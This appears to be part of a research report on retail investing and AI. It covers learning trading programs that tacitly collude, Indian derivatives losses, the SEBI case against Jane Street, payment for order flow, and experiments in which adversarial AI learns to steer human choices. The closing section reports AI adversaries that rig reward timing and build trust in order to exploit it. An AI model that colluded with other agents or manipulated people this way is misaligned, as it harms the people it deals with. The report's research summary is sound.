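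Neither study shows who loses when a language model trades well. If prices respond slowly to news, the seller who accepts too low a price might be a retail investor who hasn't read the news, or a pension fund trading on a fixed schedule. If Kelley and Tetlock are right about aggressive retail orders, some retail investors will be trading in the same direction as the model.

AI could also change how professionals compete with each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied this with simulated traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. A few of the traders know what an asset is worth and buy or sell it in a market that also contains noise traders, who place random orders. Each informed trader is a simple learning program. It keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each possible order in each situation, and updates it after every trade:

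new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and ρ is the weight the program gives to future profit. Nobody tells the programs to cooperate, and they can't communicate, but they still learn to hold back and earn more than they would by competing.

In a simplified market, two traders can each earn more by holding back than by competing. Suppose both know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8, leaving a profit of $4 a share, or $16,000 each. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. The people selling to them then get a worse price, and everyone else learns less from the price about what the share is worth.

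Holding back is hard to keep up, because either trader could make $20,250 by buying 4,500 shares while the other bought 3,000. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways the programs avoid this. When there is little random trading, an unusual price probably means someone has bought too much. The programs learn to respond by trading aggressively for a while, which makes buying too much unprofitable. When there is a lot of random trading, prices are too noisy for the programs to detect this, but they still hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. A program that tries a large order and has bad luck lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and may never try them again. Large orders have more variable results, so the programs abandon them too often. If all of them have the same flaw, they all end up trading cautiously and earning more.

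The simulation uses noise traders to represent retail investors, but their orders are random and don't respond to anything the programs do. It therefore can't show AI learning a human bias. Real firms also use more varied methods and face new competitors, and either difference could disrupt the pattern.

No published study appears to have measured how much of professionals' gains from retail investors comes from AI. Researchers would need to know which orders an AI system had chosen and what the firm would have earned with its older methods, and trading firms keep such records secret. Regulators can see more, and India's regulator has published the most detailed figures.

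### Individual losses in India's options market

India has one of the world's largest markets in equity derivatives, contracts such as options whose value depends on the price of shares or a share index. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), a study for the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), found that 87.7% of individual traders in this market lost money in the year to March 2026. Their combined loss after costs was ₹917 billion, or roughly $10 billion. These figures cover the customers of 15 brokers, about 90% of all individuals in the market.

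Options accounted for 92% of the losses. Most trading in index options took place on the day the contracts expired, when their prices are highly sensitive to the index, which should make them more appealing to people who overvalue small chances. The records don't show the traders' motives, but about 35% of those who traded derivatives over the two years held no shares or share funds at the end of the period. This casts doubt on the idea that they were using options to insure shares they owned, in which case a loss would just be the cost of the insurance.

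Before costs, derivatives trading is close to a zero-sum game, so other participants gained roughly what individuals lost. Patankar and Rath calculated that, across the whole market, individuals lost ₹722 billion before costs in the year to March 2026. Foreign investors gained ₹139 billion, and firms trading with their own money gained ₹445 billion. Ten of those firms earned about three quarters of the group's profit. These firms also supply most of the prices at which others trade, so part of their gain is payment for a service.

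Over the two years to March 2026, about 99% of the profits of both groups went to what the regulator calls "algo entities". A firm falls into this category if it places a single algorithmic order in a year. All its profits then count, including any from trades that people chose, so the 99% may overstate the share that algorithms earned. An algorithm can also be a fixed rule that a programmer wrote, with no learning involved. Individuals in the same category lost ₹517 billion before costs over the two years. They include many who had not chosen to use an algorithm but whose brokers automatically closed their positions at the end of the day.

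SEBI tightened its rules from November 2024, with changes such as limiting each exchange to weekly options on one index and requiring larger contracts. In the following financial year, the share of individuals losing money fell from 90.9% to 87.7%, and their total loss fell by 18%. The average loss per person rose slightly because small traders were the most likely to leave. Patankar and Rath don't claim that the rules caused these changes.

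### The case against Jane Street

On 3 July 2025, SEBI issued an interim order accusing companies belonging to Jane Street, an American trading firm and one of the most successful in this market, of manipulating prices. The order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), alleges ₹48.4 billion in unlawful gains over 21 days. The findings are *prima facie*, meaning SEBI thought the evidence strong enough to act on before finishing its investigation.

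The alleged method depends on a difference in size between two markets. Bank Nifty is an index of 12 Indian bank shares. On 17 January 2024, trading in options on the index was 353 times as large as trading in the shares, measured by exposure to price changes. About 1.6 million traders dealt in the options, while fewer than 5,000 dealt in the shares of all top three banks. Anyone with enough money to move the share prices could therefore change the value of a far larger quantity of options.

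SEBI alleges that Jane Street did this in two steps that day. The index had opened sharply lower after disappointing results from a large bank. During the morning, Jane Street bought ₹43.7 billion of bank shares and futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. While it was buying, it accounted for 15–25% of all trading in most of these shares. According to SEBI, this held the index up and misled people trading options. Meanwhile, Jane Street built an options position 7.3 times as large as its purchases, which would gain if the index fell. In the afternoon it sold the shares and futures, the index fell, and Jane Street made ₹7.35 billion on the options.

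SEBI identified 15 days with this pattern, on which Jane Street lost a total of ₹2 billion on shares and futures and gained ₹39 billion on options. SEBI treats the loss as the cost of the scheme. On the other six days, it alleges, Jane Street traded heavily near the close to move the index level that determined what its options paid. Three of those six days were in May 2025, after the exchange had warned the firm about its trading.

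Jane Street disputed the findings when the order appeared (Fortune, 2025) and described its trading to staff as index arbitrage. By its account, demand from option buyers had made the options expensive compared with the shares, so it sold options and bought shares. Arbitrage would also have raised share prices, and the firm would have needed to sell the shares around the time the options expired. The strongest evidence against this explanation is the mismatch in size between the two positions. An arbitrageur's positions normally roughly cancel out, but Jane Street was exposed to a large loss if the index rose.

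If Jane Street's account is right, the firm profited from option buyers' willingness to overpay, much as a short seller profits from a rush of buyers. If SEBI's account is right, the firm distorted a price the buyers relied on, so even an unbiased buyer could have lost money. Neither account requires AI, since the alleged scheme needed mainly capital and good timing.

SEBI's order suggests that the alleged manipulation may explain some of the losses of India's individual traders, but it can explain only a small share. The ₹48.4 billion is about 5% of what individuals lost before costs in the single year to March 2025, and the 21 days are spread over almost two years. Jane Street made ₹433 billion on Indian index options between January 2023 and March 2025, and SEBI has alleged that only about a tenth of this was unlawful. The order states that profits alone are no sign of illegality and that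 genuine arbitrage is acceptable.

SEBI barred Jane Street from trading in India, then lifted the bar once the firm had deposited the disputed sum in escrow. Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for more of SEBI's records. In September 2026 it argued that earlier examinations by SEBI and the exchange had found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). In October it again denied manipulating the market (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). SEBI replied that the firm already had enough material and should explain its trades (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026).

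The tribunal finished hearing the dispute over records on 21 October 2026 and said it would rule later, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). That ruling will decide only which documents Jane Street can see. SEBI told the tribunal that its investigation was still under way, and by early December neither SEBI nor the tribunal had announced a final decision on whether the firm manipulated the market.

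## Does payment for order flow cost retail investors money?

Jane Street also trades with retail investors in the United States, where it is one of a few large wholesalers. Wholesalers pay brokers to send them customers' orders, an arrangement known as payment for order flow (PFOF). Critics argue that these payments give brokers a reason to accept worse prices for their customers. Wholesalers reply that they give customers better prices than exchanges do. Most of the evidence on shares supports the wholesalers, though trading shares costs several times as much at some brokers as at others. The critics have a stronger case on options, which now account for most PFOF payments to brokers.

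### From the app to the wholesaler

Suppose the best public quotes for a share are $10.00 for anyone selling and $10.02 for anyone buying. A customer uses an app to order 100 shares. The broker passes the order to a wholesaler, which sells the customer the shares at $10.014 each, for a total of $1,001.40. At the public quote they would have cost $1,002.00, so the price improvement is $0.60.

The wholesaler then has to replace the shares it sold. If it can buy them at the midpoint between the two quotes, $10.01, it earns $0.40 and pays part of that to the broker. The average payment in the second quarter of 2025 was 11.5 cents per 100 shares, according to Global Trading's *Robinhood, Schwab led US$340m retail order flow payment bonanza in May*. At that rate, the wholesaler would keep about 28.5 cents to cover its costs and profit. The customer pays no commission and doesn't see the payment.

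The wholesaler can afford to do this because it knows the order comes from a retail investor. In the earlier example, a market maker charged one cent more than a share was worth and earned an average of three quarters of a cent per share if only one buyer in twenty was informed. The customer, the broker and the wholesaler can divide that profit among themselves.

Diverting these orders can make the exchanges more expensive for everyone else. In the same example, the market maker broke even with a two-cent spread when 20% of its customers were informed. If that share rises to 25% because retail orders go elsewhere, the market maker needs a spread of 2.5 cents. The wider spread lets wholesalers report more price improvement without giving their customers a better price. Ernst and Spatt (2022), in *Payment for Order Flow and Asset Choice*, found that this can't fully explain price improvement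 in shares. More than half of the sub-penny improvements they studied occurred when the spread was already the smallest allowed.

### What a direct order would have cost

The $0.60 figure is also correct only if the investor would have paid the full $10.02 for an order sent to the market. Levy tested this in *Payment for Order Flow and Price Improvement* by trading random stocks at random times through TD Ameritrade, Robinhood and a broker that sends orders directly to the market. The direct orders got prices that were on average 0.04% better than the best public quote, because that quote left out offers of fewer than 100 shares, called odd lots, and because some orders on exchanges are hidden.

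On a $10 share, 4 basis points is 0.4 cents, so a direct order in the example would have filled at $10.016 a share. The wholesaler's true improvement would then be $0.20, not $0.60. This is only an illustration, since Levy's average comes from many stocks with different spreads.

Levy also found a large difference in prices between the two brokers that accept payment. More than 75% of TD Ameritrade orders got the midpoint price or better, compared with 25% of Robinhood orders and about 20% of direct orders. Robinhood's result was statistically no better than trading directly. Both brokers used the same wholesalers. One wholesaler, Susquehanna, paid TD Ameritrade 10 cents per 100 shares and filled its orders at the midpoint, while it paid Robinhood 75 cents and gave no price improvement. Levy concludes that Robinhood gave up better prices in return for higher payments. However, the test included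 only two such brokers, so something else about them or their customers could explain the difference.

### Identical orders, different prices

A larger experiment is evidence against PFOF being the cause. In the test described earlier of a method for recognising retail trades, economists placed about 85,000 trades of their own. They noticed by accident that identical orders placed at the same moment got different prices at different brokers. *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (Schwarz, Barber and colleagues, 2025) reports that buying and then selling a share cost an average of 0.07% in the cheapest of six accounts and 0.46% in the most expensive, before any commission. For $1,000 of shares, that is $0.70 versus $4.60.

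The differences arose because wholesalers gave some brokers better prices than others for the same trade. The amount wholesalers paid each broker did not explain the differences, and PFOF could hardly do so because it is much smaller. Someone who buys and then sells $1,000 worth of a $10 stock trades 200 shares, for which the broker would receive roughly 23 cents at the 2025 rate. The gap between the cheapest and most expensive accounts is $3.90. Wholesalers may instead give worse prices to all of a broker's customers when those customers are better informed as a group.

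Small differences add up across the market, but estimates of the total vary widely. Olin Business School reports a calculation that one basis point is worth $2.8 billion a year to retail investors, based on $28 trillion of annual trading at five brokers. The CFA Institute's *Beyond Price Improvement* (2026) cites a Vanda Research estimate that all American retail trading in shares and exchange-traded funds came to only $5.4 trillion in 2025, which would make a basis point worth about $540 million.

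Brokers have a legal duty of "best execution", which many customers probably take to mean the best price. Huang and Schwarz (2026), two of the economists who ran the experiment, describe asking an employee of FINRA, which supervises American brokers, how six different prices could all satisfy the rule. The employee replied that the rule was "broad" and that brokers could "build their own mousetrap" for judging execution.

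### Do brokers make wholesalers compete?

A broker could get better prices by sending more orders to whichever wholesaler has been cheapest. For *Who Is Minding the Store?* (2024), Huang, Jorion and colleagues placed about 150,000 trades between December 2021 and May 2023 to find out whether brokers do this. Depending on the broker, the gap between its most and least expensive wholesalers was 42% to 151% of the average cost, and it persisted over time. Yet about two thirds of the brokers hardly changed where they sent orders, and these brokers tended to send more to the expensive wholesalers. PFOF doesn't explain their choices, because each broker received the same rate from all its wholesalers.

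Huang and colleagues calculated that trading costs would have been 34% lower on average if each broker had sent every order to the wholesaler that was cheapest in the previous month. The saving might be smaller in practice, since a wholesaler that suddenly received all of a broker's orders might raise its prices. They also found that when Jane Street began filling orders for Robinhood in early 2022, the existing wholesalers cut their charges to Robinhood's customers by an average of 14%, which suggests that they had been charging more than they needed to.

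Dyhrberg, Shkilko and Werner (2023), in *The Retail Execution Quality Landscape*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. They used four years of monthly reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires wholesalers and exchanges to file. Price improvement from wholesalers averaged 24% of the spread, counting the buyer's and seller's savings together, compared with 3% on exchanges. For companies in the S&P 500 index, the figures were 47% and 5%. Citadel Securities and Virtu, the two largest wholesalers, handled over 70% of retail orders and charged the least, apparently because of their scale. Wholesalers that charged less later received more orders, and Jane Street's arrival did not reduce costs.

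The 3% figure also suggests that Levy's correction may be too large for many orders. In the $10 example, the saving on an exchange would be only 3 cents per 100 shares, rather than 40, so the wholesaler's true improvement would be 57 cents.

The two groups probably disagree largely because they studied different orders. The official reports covered orders of 100 to 9,999 shares, while most of Huang and colleagues' orders were for about $100 or a single share. Brokers may watch the prices of larger orders closely and neglect small ones. Dyhrberg and colleagues calculate that odd lots make up only about 6% of the shares that retail investors trade, so this neglect could affect many people with small accounts without changing the average much. The reports also combine orders from all of a wholesaler's brokers. Jane Street started with different brokers at different times, so a fall in prices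 at one of them might not be visible in the total.

Larger orders can benefit in a way that price improvement doesn't measure. Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares, but sellers on the exchanges offer only 100 at $10.02 and the next 400 at $10.03. A wholesaler that sells all 500 at $10.02 gives no price improvement but saves the customer $4. Robert Battalio and Robert Jennings studied this benefit, called size improvement, using confidential data from wholesalers. According to the CFA Institute, they found that price and size improvement together were worth 6.5 times as much as the price improvement in official reports. The data covered only May 2022, and the wholesalers had an interest in the result.

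Other evidence has come from interested parties too. In 2021 Robinhood paid for a study by MIT economists that defended PFOF, while the broker Public released figures suggesting that orders sent directly to exchanges could do better (Axios, *Payment for order flow isn't so bad, analysis finds*, 2021). *Do Investors Save When Market Makers Pay?* (Adams, Kasten and Kelley, 2021) found that retail trades in shares do cost less off the exchanges, mainly because the investors are uninformed, but that the usual measures exaggerate the saving.

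### Why options cost more

An options contract normally covers 100 shares, so an option quoted at $1.00 to $1.05 costs $105 to buy and brings in $100 when sold. *Retail Trading in Options and the Rise of the Big Three Wholesalers* (Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya, 2023) found that retail investors prefer cheap weekly options, for which the spread averages 12.6%. Someone who bought such an option and immediately sold it at the quoted prices would lose about an eighth of its value, compared with 0.2% for the $10 share.

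Bryzgalova and colleagues estimated that retail investors lost $2.1 billion if they held their options for ten days, and that trading costs were $6.4 billion. But one group of retail investors made money by selling options.

Part of the wide spread covers real costs, because a market maker finds it harder to protect itself against losses on options than on shares. But the market's rules also favour some firms. Options trade on exchanges, so a wholesaler can't fill an order privately as it can with shares. Instead, it chooses an exchange where it or an affiliated market maker has a good chance of taking the other side. The SEC's *Roundtable on Options Market Structure* (2026) describes some of the privileges exchanges offer. For example, an exchange may guarantee a market maker quoting the best price 40% of an order sent to that market maker, or all of an order for five contracts or fewer.

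A rival that matches the best price therefore gets none of a small order and has less reason to compete for it. The second privilege belongs to designated market makers, firms that an exchange appoints to quote prices in a particular company's options. Citadel and Susquehanna hold 60% of these positions and buy more than 70% of retail options orders, according to Miller's *New Research Reveals High Option Trading Fees and Barriers to Competition*, which summarizes the 2026 version of Ernst and Spatt's work.

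In the earlier version, Ernst and Spatt used these appointments to estimate how PFOF affects prices. At one Chicago exchange, Citadel, which pays brokers for orders, was the designated market maker for options on Walgreens, and another firm had that role for Coca-Cola. At a Miami exchange, Citadel had Coca-Cola and the other firm had Walgreens. Comparing both companies' options on both exchanges separates the effect of the market maker from anything specific to a company or an exchange. Ernst and Spatt repeated the comparison across many companies and exchanges.

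Ernst and Spatt found that customers got worse prices when the designated market maker paid for orders. On an option priced at $2, the difference was 1%, or 2 cents per share. Customers lost $2 per contract while the broker received about 40 cents, so they lost about five times as much as their brokers gained. Ernst and Spatt applied the 1% difference to $770 billion of trades made through exchanges' price improvement auctions over 26 months, and estimated that customers lost more than $7 billion. This estimate is rough because they applied the same percentage loss to every trade.

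### Comparing brokers' options prices

Huang and Schwarz placed about 7,000 options orders at six brokers between March and June 2024. They expected every broker to get the same prices, because the trades happen on the same exchanges and the market makers don't know whose orders they are filling. But prices differed across brokers by almost the whole spread. The last column of the table applies their results to an option with a five-cent spread, for which trading at the public quote costs $2.50 more per contract than trading at the midpoint.

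| Broker | Payment to broker per contract | Price improvement, as a share of the spread | Customer's cost per contract, before fees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanguard | none | 51.5% | $0.08 gain |
| Fidelity | 10.1 cents | 40.5% | $0.48 |
| Schwab | 45.7 cents | 33.2% | $0.84 |
| TD Ameritrade | 39.3 cents | 19.0% | $1.55 |
| E*Trade | 38.9 cents | 18.8% | $1.56 |
| Robinhood | 65.8 cents | 7.2% | $2.14 |

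Wholesalers can treat brokers differently because they decide what happens to an order before it becomes anonymous. They choose how often to put a broker's orders into an auction, where other firms can offer a better price, and they set the auction's starting price. These two decisions accounted for 90% of the differences. Vanguard's orders went to auction about three times as often as Robinhood's and got more price improvement when they did.

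The correlation between payment and price improvement was −0.91, where −1 would mean that the two moved in perfectly opposite directions. Six brokers are not many, and Schwab's customers did better than TD Ameritrade's even though Schwab received more. Still, the result agrees with that of Ernst and Spatt, who used a different method. Huang and Schwarz found that the variation between brokers had very little to do with how informed their customers were. Robinhood's published figures for all its customers' orders show price improvement of 12.5%, or 9.3% in the options used in the experiment, but either figure would still put it last.

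The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Empirical Research on U.S. Retail Options Markets* objects that the experiment used only market orders, which accept the best available price. Market orders made up 7% of options orders at the average broker in the sample. Most of the others were limit orders, in which the customer names the worst acceptable price. The committee also found that brokers received 33 cents per contract for limit orders that had to wait to be filled, compared with 27 cents for market orders. It concludes that the experiment provides little evidence about retail options trading as a whole.

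Huang and Schwarz reply that the committee counted every order customers submitted, including those that never led to a trade. At the brokers in the sample that accept payment, 62% of the volume customers traded came from orders that could trade immediately, whether market or limit orders. The economists found that these limit orders got similar prices to market orders. Their reply largely answers the objection for customers who want to trade at once, but it doesn't show how brokers treat customers who set a price and wait.

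The SEC staff reviewed the dispute without taking a side. They cite Hendershott and colleagues, who conclude that researchers need more detailed data to establish how PFOF affects the spread. The experiment clearly shows that customers of different brokers get different prices, but it gives weaker evidence of why.

### What brokers earn when customers choose options

PFOF gives brokers a reason to prefer customers who trade options. Ernst and Spatt give the example of a customer with $1,000 to invest. If the customer buys stock at $25 a share, they get 40 shares, and the broker receives about 8 cents in PFOF. If they buy options at $5 per share covered, they get options on 200 shares, and the broker receives about 80 cents. When brokers charged a $5 commission on every trade, PFOF made an options trade covering 100 shares only 4% more lucrative for them than a trade in 100 shares. Without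 commissions, the options trade is twice as lucrative.

Most payment for order flow now comes from options. Fourteen large American brokers received $3 billion for options orders in 2025 and $1.4 billion for share orders, according to figures from Moody's Ratings reported by Investment Executive. In the second quarter of that year, options brought in $270.5 million of the $342.6 million that Robinhood received, according to Global Trading. Market makers paid an average of 56 cents per contract for orders from Robinhood's customers and 40 cents for orders from Schwab's. Schwab told Global Trading that payments play no part in its decisions about where to send orders. The payments give brokers an incentive to promote options, but they don't prove that any particular broker has acted on it.

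Same-day options, which expire on the day they are traded, strengthen the incentive. Someone who wants to bet on a share for a month could buy one monthly option, or a new same-day option on each of about 20 trading days. Buying daily gives the broker many more orders to sell, and the customer pays part of the spread each time. Citadel Securities (2026) reports that same-day options make up nearly half of the retail options volume it handles, up from about 30% in 2025 and 13% in 2021. Across the whole market, including professionals, they make up over 28% of options volume.

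Citadel Securities, which profits from this trading, says investors increasingly use options to hedge and manage risk. A same-day option can do this, for example by protecting a shareholder on the day a company reports earnings. But speakers at an SEC meeting in April 2026 associated the growth of same-day options among younger investors with frequent trading and forced liquidations, according to Sidley's *U.S. SEC Options Market Structure Roundtable Contemplates Targeted Reforms* (2026). In a forced liquidation, the broker closes a customer's position, usually because the account can't cover the risk.

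Ernst and Spatt also simulated how retail investors' options portfolios could perform. They drew groups of 50 options from actual retail trades and assumed that the buyer held them until they expired. Half of these portfolios lost more than 90% of their value. Many investors sell before expiry, so the simulation doesn't measure their actual losses, but it shows how much riskier buying options is than buying shares.

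### Which part exploits a bias?

Charging customers less because they cost less to serve is ordinary segmentation, as when an insurer offers careful drivers cheaper cover. To a wholesaler, someone who puts $200 into an index fund every month is uninformed because they don't know where the price will go in the next few minutes. They aren't making a mistake by trading, and they may get a better price because the wholesaler can recognise them as uninformed.

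Wholesalers also fill orders from people who trade too often or buy whatever is in the news. They profit from those errors, much as brokers did when they charged commissions. The experiments on prices can't measure this income, because even an unwise trade can get an excellent price. For shares, though, the payment itself seems mostly to divide the savings from segmentation. The large differences between brokers are a problem for customers, but PFOF doesn't appear to be the main cause.

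The high cost of options trades is closer to exploitation because customers can easily overlook it. Suppose one broker charges no fee but gets price improvement of only 10% of a five-cent spread, and another charges $1 per contract but fills orders at the midpoint. Huang and Schwarz calculate that trading one contract costs $2 at the first broker and $1 at the second. One broker passes some of its PFOF on to customers, so people who look only at the visible charges will think the broker is paying them to trade.

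Customers may fail to notice the difference without being biased, because options brokers don't publish the prices they get and it is reasonable to infer that "best execution" guarantees the best price. But evidence from investment funds suggests that missing information may not be the only reason. Huang and Schwarz cite research by Barber, Odean and Zheng which found that investors gave far more attention to charges taken when they bought a fund than to marketing fees included in its annual expenses. If options traders behave the same way, brokers will gain customers by replacing visible fees with worse prices.

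This resembles the hotel with the expensive extras, except that an options trader can't avoid the cost so easily. A trader who sets a limit price near the midpoint and waits may miss the trade. Someone who wants to trade at once would do better to change brokers, so a broker with good prices should be able to win customers by advertising them. According to Huang and Schwarz, no broker publishes figures on its options prices, even though several would have compared well in their experiment.

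Whether brokers should offer options to people who overvalue small chances is a harder question. Robinhood's chief executive, Vladimir Tenev, told a congressional committee in 2021 that his customers' results should be compared with not investing, rather than with the market as a whole. Ernst and Spatt accept that some people might invest only because large possible gains attract them, and that it is hard to say whether a broker harms them by offering what they want. That argument might justify offering options, but it doesn't justify giving the buyer a worse price.

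### Auctions, disclosure and bans

In December 2022 the SEC proposed the Order Competition Rule, which would have put many retail stock orders into an auction before a wholesaler could fill them. In the $10 example, a pension fund that wanted the shares a customer was selling could have offered $10.01, giving both of them a better price than the public quotes. The proposal depended on institutions choosing to bid.

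Dyhrberg and colleagues examined data on institutional trading and concluded that this was likely for large companies but not for many of the smaller ones that retail investors trade. They also warned that auctions would remove a hidden benefit of the present system. Brokers judge a wholesaler on its prices across all stocks, so it has to offer good prices on small, hard-to-trade stocks to keep receiving the easier orders. If each order were auctioned separately, firms could ignore the hard-to-trade stocks. *On the Potential Cost of Mandating Qualified Auctions for Marketable Retail Orders* (2023), by Battalio and Jennings, also criticised the SEC's analysis.

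This defence of the present system assumes that brokers monitor wholesalers closely, but Huang and colleagues found that many do not, at least for small orders. The SEC never tested the auctions, and in June 2025 it withdrew the proposal for them, along with a plan for a stricter duty of best execution (SEC, *Regulation Best Execution*, 2025; Proskauer). It said it would have to issue new proposals to return to either subject.

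A third 2022 proposal, on disclosure, did become law. Since 1 August 2026, large brokers as well as wholesalers have had to collect figures on the prices they get for customers' share orders, including odd lots. The first monthly reports were due by the end of September, according to the CFA Institute. Since 1 November, firms have also had to compare their prices with the best displayed offer of any size. If someone is offering 50 shares at $10.016, the wholesaler's price of $10.014 counts as a saving of 0.2 cents per share rather than 0.6. The new measure still leaves out hidden orders, and the reports don't show what each wholesaler charges each broker's customers.

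The disclosure rule doesn't cover options. The SEC raised the possibility of similar reports for options in 2004, and one of its directors said in April 2026 that the question was still relevant, according to Mondo Visione. Huang and Schwarz disagree with the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation about PFOF, but they all want the rule extended to options. Huang and Schwarz would also require brokers to show the estimated total cost in dollars on the order screen, which would help customers who would never look for a monthly report.

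FINRA's guidance already forbids brokers from negotiating payments in a way that reduces customers' price improvement. Some brokers say in their filings that they don't do this, but the guidance has not prevented the differences that Huang and Schwarz found. The clearest rule on price requires trades to take place at the best public quote or better. When a broker's customers get little price improvement, this rule is the main limit on how bad their prices can be. The SEC held a meeting in September 2025 to discuss abolishing it.

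The European Union amended its Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation in 2024 to ban brokers from accepting payment for order flow on retail orders, although countries where the practice already existed could exempt their own firms until 30 June 2026. In many countries, retail orders go to exchanges rather than wholesalers. Dyhrberg and colleagues estimate that sending American retail orders for shares to exchanges would probably leave investors worse off, because they would share the cost of trading with better-informed institutions.

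Banning the payments wouldn't necessarily end segmentation. Vanguard accepts no payment for options orders, and its customers got the best prices in Huang and Schwarz's experiment. Brokers that lost the income might start charging fees again, but customers could still gain if the payments cause those brokers' worse prices. At Robinhood, a fee of 66 cents per contract would fully replace the payment, while prices as good as Vanguard's would save a customer about $2.20 per contract on an option with a five-cent spread.

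## Can a machine learn a person's habits of choice well enough to steer them?

A wholesaler can profit from a retail investor's order without influencing the decision to trade, but a system that steers people has to predict how they will react to things it hasn't done yet. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that learn to make such predictions from records of people's choices, and tested them on paid participants in three simple computer games.

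### Practising on a simulated person

The researchers first record people playing a game under ordinary conditions, then use the records to train a recurrent neural network. This program keeps a running summary of the game so far and uses it to predict the player's next choice. The summary lets the network learn habits that depend on history, such as switching sides after two disappointments. The networks in this study were tiny, with no more than ten units each.

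A second program, the adversary, then trains against the trained network, which simulates a human player. The adversary controls what the simulated player sees or wins, and scores a point whenever the player makes the researchers' target choice. It learns to raise its total score over the whole game through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. For the first of the three games, the researchers trained it for up to 900,000 steps, which would be impractical with people.

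Finally, the adversary plays against real people. The network no longer makes choices. It only updates its summary after each of the person's moves, and the adversary uses the summary to decide what to do next. The network was trained on other players, so its only information about this person comes from the current game.

### Hiding half the rewards

In the first game, people choose between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice they see either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one, but only for the square they chose. Before each round, the adversary sets whether each square will pay, and it must give each square exactly 25 rewards. The adversary was trained on records from 484 players and then tested on 157 new ones, who chose the target square 70% of the time.

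The adversary did this mainly by placing the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose it, which Dezfouli and colleagues call "burning" them. Prediction makes this possible. Suppose that in half of the 100 rounds, the adversary can tell that the person has a 90% chance of choosing the target, and in the other half, the person is equally likely to choose either square. The adversary puts all 50 rewards in the predictable rounds.

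| | Target square | Other square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards available | 25 | 25 |
| Times chosen, on average | 70 | 30 |
| Rewards found, on average | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of choices that paid | 32% | 8% |

Both squares offer the same total reward, but the target appears to give rewards almost four times as often. Anyone auditing the game would have to check the timing of the rewards as well as their totals.

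The real adversary also had to make people predictable. In simulations, it often began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated player had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards while the player was choosing the target. It rewarded the target only occasionally, saving the rest of those rewards for later. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, find nothing and return to the target. With these players, the adversary placed a reward on the other square immediately after each failed visit.

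People who are steered this way may not be making an error. The player in the table has good reason to think that the target pays better, because the adversary controlled what they could find out. Dezfouli and colleagues also steered Q-learning, a standard learning program that keeps a running estimate of what each option pays, much as the simulated traders in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market do. The program chose the target 73% of the time. A learner can therefore be steered without any specifically human weakness, because it learns from rigged evidence. Dezfouli and colleagues regard the habits their networks pick up as generalised cognitive biases, but leave the connection with familiar biases to future research.

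### An adversary for the wrong learner

The adversary trained against Q-learning used a different plan. It gave the target a few rewards in the first half of the game and gave the other square none. Towards the end it burned the other square's rewards, while paying more often on the target to offset any that the learner found. Dezfouli and colleagues then swapped the two adversaries in simulation:

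| Adversary trained on | Simulated player | Target chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human choices | Human | 76% |
| Human choices | Q-learning | 55% |
| Q-learning choices | Q-learning | 74% |
| Q-learning choices | Human | 58% |

Wasting rewards on the other square works only if the adversary correctly predicts when the player won't choose it. When it is wrong, the player finds a reward there and has a reason to go back.

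Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had found the same weakness in simulations of reward schedules fixed in advance. A Q-learning program chose the target 64% of the time under a schedule designed for Q-learning, but only 53% of the time under one designed for a different model of choice. That was slightly worse than the 55% from simply putting all the target's rewards at the start and all the other side's rewards at the end.

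Real people were also harder to steer than the simulated ones, choosing the target 70% of the time rather than 76%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from those in the training records. More generally, they explain that manipulating the game creates situations that are rare or absent in records of ordinary play, and the network's predictions there may be poor. They kept the networks small to reduce this risk.

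### Attention and trust

The second game tests self-control. People see 350 shapes, one after another, and must press the space bar for 90% of them but hold back for the rest. The adversary chose only the order of the shapes, without any information about how a particular person was doing. People made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random order.

In the training records, people had more trouble holding back later in the game, so the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. It couldn't put them all there, because people would then have had to stay alert only briefly. The effect was small, at 2.2 extra errors, and people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. The 139 who faced the adversary played after the 770 in the comparison group. Still, the result suggests that a system can exploit a common lapse of attention without observing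 the individual.

The third game is about trust. A person receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can send any part of it to a partner. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. If the person sends 10, the partner receives 30. Returning 10 leaves both with 20, while returning nothing leaves the partner with 30 and the person with 10.

Dezfouli and colleagues recorded 232 people playing with a partner that returned random amounts. They generally sent more after a generous repayment. The researchers then trained two adversaries to play the partner, one of them to earn as much as possible for itself. This adversary repaid well in the early rounds, even when people had sent very little, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random partner had.

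The other adversary differed from the selfish one only in its goal, which was to make both players' total earnings equal. It also began by building trust, because a person who sends fewer than 5 units finishes the round ahead whatever the partner does. In a test with 155 people, it left a smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish adversary or the random partner.

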